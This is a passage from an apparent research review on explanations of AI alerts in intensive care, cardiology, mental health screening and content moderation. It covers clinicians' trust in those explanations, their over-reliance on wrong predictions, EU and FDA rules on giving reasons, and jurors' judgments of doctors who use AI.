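Attribution methods often disagree about a single prediction. In 2024, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about this disagreement for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. None of the clinicians had used an AI-driven alert at work, and three came from units that still charted on paper.

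The researchers showed them a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient will deteriorate. For each of two patients, they displayed the top three factors from one explanation method and then from another. For the first patient, one method put the vital sign that later triggered the alarm at the top of its list, while the other left it out. For the second patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

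The clinicians were mostly untroubled and cared far more about whether the alert was accurate. Twelve of the 14 said they would treat the explanation as a prompt to review the patient, alongside everything else they knew. Three said that different evidence can lead to the same decision. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because it was the staff's job to find out what was wrong.

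That attitude is reasonable if the only response to an alert is to go and look at the patient, because the nurse goes to the same bed whether the explanation gives heart rate or breathing as the reason. It would be less reasonable if the explanation affected what the nurse did on arrival, or whether the nurse went at all.

The interviews also covered only patients for whom the prediction was correct, because the researchers wanted to know whether a poor explanation would put clinicians off a good alert. On a ward, clinicians don't yet know whether an alert is correct, and being willing to overlook a poor explanation of an accurate prediction doesn't help them find out. Some answers hint that clinicians in that position might tend to favour explanations that support what they already believe. Twelve of them said or implied that they trusted the tool more when it agreed with their own thinking,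 and one doctor preferred the second method's list because "it fits with my ground truth".

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and to inexperienced staff, and matter less as people learn how well it performs. The TREWS interviews suggest the same. But the Australian participants in Rahman's study spoke to the researchers only once, about a prototype, so they were mainly predicting how they would feel.

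### Preferring an explanation and agreeing with a wrong prediction

Haas and colleagues asked 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany to compare three explanations of a model's prediction that a patient had an 83% risk of worsening heart failure. The first was a SHAP bar chart. The second was a table of counterfactuals, showing blood results that would have produced a lower risk. The third, from a method called Anchors, was a short rule under which two results beyond certain thresholds were enough for a high risk.

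Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the SHAP chart first, and ten ranked the rule last. They liked the chart because they could read it quickly, though seven needed help interpreting its values. Six misread the counterfactuals, which were separate scenarios, as one patient's results over time.

The clinicians' reasons for these preferences weren't very consistent. They praised one explanation for confirming what they knew and criticised another for the same thing. Ten of the 15 said that the SHAP chart agreed with their clinical experience. It gave most weight to NT-proBNP, a substance that a strained heart releases, which one cardiologist would have guessed at first glance. Ten also complained that they learned nothing new from the Anchors rule. Neither reaction is much evidence of whether the explanation would help them catch a mistake, since a false alarm could also rest on a high NT-proBNP.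 Eleven thought that the SHAP chart helped them recognise when to trust the model, but they had seen it for only one prediction.

The counterfactuals drew a more serious objection. In one, raising the patient's haemoglobin lowered the risk, and a cardiologist worried that somebody might order a transfusion, which "wouldn't be the right step". Another clinician pointed out that doctors can't directly influence NT-proBNP. Attributions can be misread in the same way, but a table of "what if" values looks much more like a treatment plan.

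Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, also recorded whether clinicians agreed with the predictions. Ten doctors at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, reviewed the cases of real COVID-19 patients from its emergency department. Models predicted whether each patient needed a hospital bed or could go home. The doctors saw SHAP, a small decision tree, and the workings of a second model that was interpretable by design. SHAP was again the favourite overall. Specialists in infectious diseases chose it in 72% of cases, but emergency doctors chose it in only 44% and the tree in 36%. One emergency doctor said that the tree resembled their mental flowcharts.

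Each doctor judged ten patients, and the researchers made sure that five of the ten predictions were wrong. On average, the doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions. Even if they disagreed only with wrong predictions, they accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%.

This figure doesn't show that explanations caused the agreement, because nobody judged the cases without them. The doctors also saw the five correct predictions first, which could have made them less careful with the later ones. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done with that patient during the pandemic. Some of those decisions were probably close calls, so agreeing with the model in those cases would not have been a serious error.

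The doctors' opinions of AI were a poor guide to how often they agreed with it. The two who called themselves sceptical agreed with 90% of the predictions, while the three who were familiar with AI agreed with 70% to 80%. Two doctors thought aloud as they worked. One of them spent longer studying the patients whose predictions were wrong, which suggests that the doctor suspected a problem, but still agreed with nine predictions out of ten. With only ten participants, these patterns may be due to chance, but they suggest that a hospital can't rely on sceptical doctors to catch the model's mistakes.

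### What clinicians ask for

Psychologists at an online clinic in Denmark gave the most detailed account of what they would want before relying on a model. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five of the nine people who screen the clinic's patients. The model uses questionnaires to suggest treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. Its screen shows how likely each option is, how uncertain that estimate is, and which answers count for and against the option.

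The psychologists tried the system on four invented patients. One was a man afraid of bridges and heights, whose questionnaire totals were all low. Several psychologists were unsure about him until the explanation pointed to his answer that he had a phobia. "Oh, didn't see that," said one. This is a small but clear example of how Guo and colleagues think an explanation can help an imperfect reader.

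The psychologists relied most on the display of uncertainty. They would use the model to send clear cases on to an interview, but not to turn anyone away. All five objected that the model ignored what patients had written in their own words. A patient's scores may suggest straightforward depression, while the text shows that the clinic can't help or that the patient is at risk of suicide. No explanation of the model could make up for this, though an accurate one would at least show that the model didn't use the text.

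The psychologists' trust in the model grew as they used it, largely because it kept agreeing with them. One saw the problem with this, adding, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well." The developers had trained the model on treatments that the clinic's own psychologists had chosen for past patients, so a good deal of agreement was to be expected. The agreement shows that the model has learned the clinic's habits, but not whether those habits are right. The psychologists asked for evidence of the model's validity, which the interviewers had not given them.

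Clinicians in the different studies asked for many of the same things. The last column below suggests how a sepsis alert could provide them.

| Request | Who made it | What a sepsis alert could show |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ranges | Heart specialists and nurses (Haas and colleagues) | The lab's normal range beside a lactate of 3.4 |
| Trends | The same group, and 10 of the 14 intensive care staff (Rahman and colleagues) | Lactate has doubled in four hours |
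| History and context | 9 of the 14 intensive care staff, and all five psychologists (Kelly and colleagues) | Takes steroids, had surgery last week |
| Certainty | 6 of the 14 intensive care staff | A range around the risk score |
| Evidence that the tool works | 9 of the 14 intensive care staff, the psychologists, and TREWS users (Henry and colleagues) | How many of this hospital's alerts are right |
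| A next step | Some of the intensive care staff | No blood culture taken yet |

Most of these requests are for facts about the patient or about how often the tool is right. Explaining more precisely how the model weighted its inputs would satisfy very few of them. The exceptions included a German cardiologist who wanted to understand the algorithm. The psychologists also liked seeing the evidence for and against, but they liked that display because it used questionnaire scores they already knew how to read.

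The features people asked for may not help them, and some of the requests conflict. Half of the Australians wanted explanations to be brief and optional, which is hard to reconcile with adding a history, a trend and a margin of error. Haas and colleagues suggest showing a simple chart first and putting the rest behind a click. The TREWS users had a similar design, but they were usually too busy to click.

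Trends and next steps seem the safest things to add to an alert. A cardiologist said that a risk of 83% meant little on its own, but that a tenfold rise would be a reason to phone the patient at once. Pointing out a missing blood culture is useful because a nurse can confirm that it is missing and do something about it, whether or not the alert is right.

### Moderators

None of these interviews or observations involved content moderators. The Snapchat experiment comes closest because its participants were professional moderators, but its researchers chose the posts and the displays. So it can't show what moderators normally see about why a post was flagged, what targets they have to meet, or how often they would open an explanation if doing so took one click.

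Moderators probably have even less time than clinicians. The two Italian doctors who thought aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart, the quickest of their three explanations to read. The Snapchat moderators took about 18 seconds to deal with an entire post. Such a chart could double the time per post, so moderators need explanations they can read almost at a glance, such as tags on the words.

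False flags can also make a tool fail before its explanations matter, as happened with Lai and colleagues' model on Reddit and the old alert at Duke. Better explanations would not have reduced the number of interruptions in either case.

A platform with a usable classifier could test explanations much faster than a hospital could. At the Snapchat pace, a moderator reviews nearly 200 posts an hour. If one flag in ten is wrong, the moderator would see about 20 wrong flags an hour. Detecting a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 40% requires roughly 800 decisions on wrong flags, which would take one moderator about 40 hours of ordinary work. Those hours would be better spread over many moderators. A second team would also have to review the posts carefully to establish which flags were wrong, and that review would be the main expense.

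## Legal duties to give reasons, and whether explanations meet them

A doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert may have to defend that decision in court, and a platform that removes a post in the European Union has to tell the author why. The law mostly requires reasons about the patient or the post. An attribution that explains an AI flag describes the model, so it may not meet these duties on its own.

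### Explaining a flag and justifying a decision

Someone who questions a decision may want to know any of three things.

| Question | The sepsis alert | The post about refugees |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model flag the case? | Lactate and heart rate raised the score | "Rats" and "drive them out" raised the score |
| Why did the professional act? | The patient was confused and had a positive urine culture, so the nurse called the doctor | The moderator read the post as calling refugees vermin, which the rules forbid |
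| Was the decision right? | Depends on whether the patient had sepsis, or was likely enough to have it | Depends on what the post means and what the rule covers |

An attribution answers only the question in the top row, and only if it is faithful.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) draws on earlier work to distinguish an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons for accepting it. Courts also separate the quality of the reasons from the quality of the decision. The EU's Court of Justice treats an inadequate statement of reasons from an EU institution as a procedural defect, whether or not the decision was lawful in substance.

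Good reasons can therefore accompany a bad decision, and they are useful partly because they let readers see that it is bad. In one of Brandes' invented examples, a system classed a change to a clinical trial as "material" under a rule that covered only changes made after enrolment began. The record accurately stated the rule and the dates, so a reader could see that the change was made too early for the rule to apply. In another example, Brandes falsified the record of a vote, and a reader could not have detected this from the record.

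Reasons written after a decision are a particular problem. American courts review a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time and are suspicious of what the Supreme Court calls "post hoc rationalization". A moderator could accept a flag after a glance and then let a language model add a paragraph about dehumanising speech. That paragraph might justify the removal, but it would not be why the moderator removed the post.

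### What the Digital Services Act requires of platforms

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on content moderation. Under Article 17 of the text published by the Council of the European Union, a service that restricts a post because it is illegal or breaks the service's own rules must send the author a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement has to include:

- the restriction, and where relevant its duration and the countries it covers;
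- the facts relied on, including whether the decision followed a report from a user;
- any use of automation to find the post or decide what to do with it;
- the law or rule the post broke, and why the post breaks it;
- how to challenge the decision.

The platform must disclose that it used a classifier, but nothing in this list expressly requires it to say which words drove the score. Its main duty is to explain the case. The statement must also be specific enough for the author to use the right to challenge it.

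In the earlier example of the refugee's complaint, the refugee would have to guess what was wrong if the platform said only that the post "violated our community standards". If it instead said "your post calls refugees rats", the refugee could answer that the words were a neighbour's. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, similarly argues in a complaint about YouTube that users need specific reasons to decide whether to change their behaviour or challenge a restriction.

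Software may remove the post without any human involvement, but a person must be involved later if the author complains. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge, and platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are mostly exempt. Article 20 doesn't specify how closely staff must look at each complaint, so a reviewer who approves most of the software's suggestions might satisfy it. But the reviewer also has the author's account of what the post meant, which the classifier lacked.

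The duty to give reasons is uneven. If a user reports an abusive post and the platform leaves it up, the platform must tell that user its decision and how to contest it. But if only software flagged the post, a moderator who wrongly rejects the flag doesn't have to give anyone a statement of reasons.

### What the published statements contain

Online platforms also have to send their statements of reasons to a public database, without personal data. Brandes drew one statement from each of 25 platforms and looked for an explanation of why the item broke the rule. Eighteen statements had no such explanation in their free text. Under a stricter reading, only one statement had an explanation. It said that a browser extension had requested two named permissions it didn't use. Another statement had the French word for "empty" in the field where platforms must state the facts.

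The sample is small, 23 of the statements came from a single day, and a language model coded them before Brandes checked the results. Using one statement per platform also gives a national marketplace as much weight as a huge social network. But other researchers have found much the same. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites earlier work in which nearly half of the platforms examined gave no meaningful information beyond the mandatory category. It also cites an estimate from *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal and colleagues, 2024) that over 99.8% of statements rely on the platform's own terms rather than on a law.

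The form may encourage vagueness. Platforms choose one of 17 broad categories, including "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Ranucci and colleagues point out that anything a platform's terms prohibit is also a violation of those terms. A platform that removes the post about refugees could therefore truthfully choose either that category or the one for illegal or harmful speech, and the reader would learn almost nothing from the first.

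Even the disclosures about automation are unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million statements from eight platforms in the second half of 2025 with those platforms' periodic reports. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their periodic reports but marked no statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as not automated, although it made them almost instantly.

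The database doesn't show exactly what users receive. It leaves out the posts and, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the options for redress, which matter only to the person who gets the statement. The statements sent to users may also explain the decision better than the public entries do, but researchers would need those statements and the posts to check.

Appeal outcomes provide a little more evidence about whether decisions were right. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Independent dispute bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they closed. People are more likely to appeal when they think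 they have a good case, so these figures are not error rates for moderation as a whole. They do show that a right to challenge decisions leads to many corrections, even when the published reasons are poor. It is unknown whether better reasons would lead to more successful appeals or fewer hopeless ones.

### The American test of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a clinician's decision. It must also be intended to let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

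The FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria twice in January 2026, and the version of 29 January is current. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is guidance, so it does not bind developers. To meet the fourth criterion, it recommends that they provide:

- the purpose of the software and the patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, and why they are relevant;
- a plain description of how the developers built and tested it, including the data and the results;
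- relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected values.

A SHAP chart supplies little of this. It lists some inputs, but not how often the software is right or whether an important test result is missing. The FDA does say that understanding how the logic applied to a particular patient helps clinicians, but its example is matching the patient's data to the criteria in a treatment guideline. A doctor can look up a guideline and disagree with it, which is much harder to do with a neural network's weights.

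No explanation would exempt a sepsis alert from regulation as a device. The FDA lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a regulated device, reasoning that in an urgent situation a clinician is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis for the recommendation. It also warns that urgency makes people over-rely on automation, but cites only a 2004 conference paper for this. The conclusion is still plausible, since the theory about the effort of checking predicts it and users of the TREWS alert had little time to explore its starred reasons.

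Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the new version moves the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion, where the 2022 version had it, to the fourth. This ties the limit directly to whether there is time for a review, but the guidance still does not define which decisions are "time-critical". In one of the FDA's examples, a forecast of heart problems at some future date could escape regulation, but a forecast for the next 24 hours could not.

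An alert that fails the test is still legal, but the FDA can demand evidence about the device instead of assuming that a clinician will catch its mistakes. Software that reads X-rays fails the first criterion, so adding a heatmap can't exempt it. The test's weakness is that it concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do. The FDA says developers may "in some cases" need usability testing, but it doesn't generally ask them to show that clinicians who see the basis for a recommendation reject more of the wrong ones.

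### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Three of its articles bear on explanations.

| Article | What it requires | Who benefits directly |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately, with instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations | The hospital and its staff |
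| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system, which includes interpreting its output correctly, staying aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and being able to override it | The person overseeing the system |
| 86 | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | The person affected by the decision |

None of these articles requires SHAP or any other particular method. Article 13 mentions information that helps explain an output only "where applicable". A hospital could reasonably argue that a bar chart does less to help a nurse use an alert appropriately than the alert's error rate, a list of the patients it works badly for and a warning about missing data.

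Article 14, which requires that people can effectively oversee the system, comes closest to the idea of appropriate reliance. A person can know about over-reliance and have an override button but still be unable to tell which alerts are wrong. The most direct evidence of effective oversight would be that people do catch the system's errors.

Article 86 gives patients only a limited right to an explanation. It covers only systems listed in Annex III, and only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Most medical AI counts as high-risk because it is part of a regulated medical device, not because Annex III lists it. Annex III does include emergency patient triage, so a sepsis alert in an emergency department might qualify, though the same alert on a ward would not. Annex III does not list ordinary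 content moderation, so a person whose post was removed has to rely on the Digital Services Act.

Where the right applies, it covers the decision as well as the software, so an attribution would be only part of the explanation owed to the patient. The hospital would also have to explain that the nurse called the doctor, what the doctor found, and why the doctor gave or withheld antibiotics.

An amendment to the Act has also postponed these duties. It came into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The right in Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, so it will presumably have little practical effect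 before December 2027.

### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with an AI

Besides transparency laws, a doctor may consider how a jury would judge the decision if the patient came to harm.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 American adults read about a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, people judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect the doctor. Following AI advice can therefore help a doctor's defence when the advice is standard care.

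Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested a case closer to a flag in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if an AI had spotted the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had also missed it and 56% if there was no AI. A second version, about a missed lung cancer, showed the same pattern.

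The risk of a lawsuit gives clinicians a reason to accept flags they doubt. A nurse who correctly dismisses four false sepsis alerts will never have to defend those decisions in court, but might have to defend dismissing a fifth alert that was right if the patient died. Jurors would then see one ignored warning without the false alarms that made ignoring it seem reasonable.

Jurors may be less likely to blame a clinician if they know how often the AI's alerts are wrong. When Bernstein and colleagues told participants that half of the AI's positive findings were wrong, the share who blamed the radiologist for a missed bleed fell from about 73% to 49%. The fall was much smaller in the lung cancer version and could have been due to chance. Still, the bleed result suggests that a hospital's record of how often its alerts are right could protect staff as well as inform them.

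Neither experiment tested whether an explanation changes how much people blame the radiologist. A heatmap over the bleed might well make the radiologist look worse, because in hindsight the software had marked the exact spot. The participants were also members of the public reading short descriptions. A real jury hears expert witnesses and discusses the case, which could weaken or strengthen the effect.

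### Whether having to justify a decision makes people check

The pressure to justify a decision can also benefit the patient if it makes the clinician look more carefully. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found some support for this. Students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Those who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from over-relying on the aid. The result may not carry over to nurses, because the students' instruments gave them a dependable way to check the aid, while a nurse who wants to check a sepsis alert has only ambiguous evidence.

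The effect of a duty to give reasons also depends on who will hear them and when people learn of the duty. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), reviewing earlier experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, concluded that people think most carefully when they know in advance that they will have to justify themselves to someone whose opinion they don't know. People tend to adopt that person's opinion if they know it, and to defend what they have already done if they learn of the duty only after deciding.

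The first pattern fits the nurses at Duke who expected the doctor's questions and so checked patients' charts before phoning. A moderator may be in the opposite position if the company's quality checkers usually side with the classifier, because the easiest decision to justify is then the classifier's. A platform could reduce that pressure by having its checkers judge a sample of posts without seeing the flag.

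A duty to write reasons doesn't by itself prevent over-reliance. In the experiment on reporting illegal posts, participants had to give reasons, yet many of those shown a single wrong suggestion still chose the wrong legal category. If the software supplies a rationale, writing the reasons may take no thought.

### Protection for the professional, or a way to shift the blame

Fairness is one reason to give professionals explanations. If a hospital expects a nurse to answer for a decision, the nurse should be able to see what the software based its flag on. A recorded explanation can also help the patient later, even if the nurse didn't spot a fault at the time. For example, if an investigator finds that an alert was based on an out-of-date lab result, the patient has grounds to complain and the hospital can look for other patients with the same problem.

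Critics worry that an explanation could shift more of the blame for a system's mistakes onto the person using it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. When a nurse uses software that explains its flags, the developer can say that the software displayed its reasons, and the hospital can say that a qualified person reviewed them, so the nurse appears to be at fault.

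That is fair only if the nurse could have used the explanation to find the error. In the trial with deliberately biased models, heatmaps that pointed to the fault did not clearly protect clinicians against it, and most explanations of sepsis alerts contain even less information about the model's faults. It would be unreasonable to hold a nurse responsible for missing something that hundreds of clinicians missed in an experiment without time pressure.

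The two arguments mostly concern different uses of the same display, one in a later investigation and the other at the moment of decision. A hospital can keep attributions for investigations without treating their presence on the screen as proof that the nurse had a fair chance to catch the mistake.
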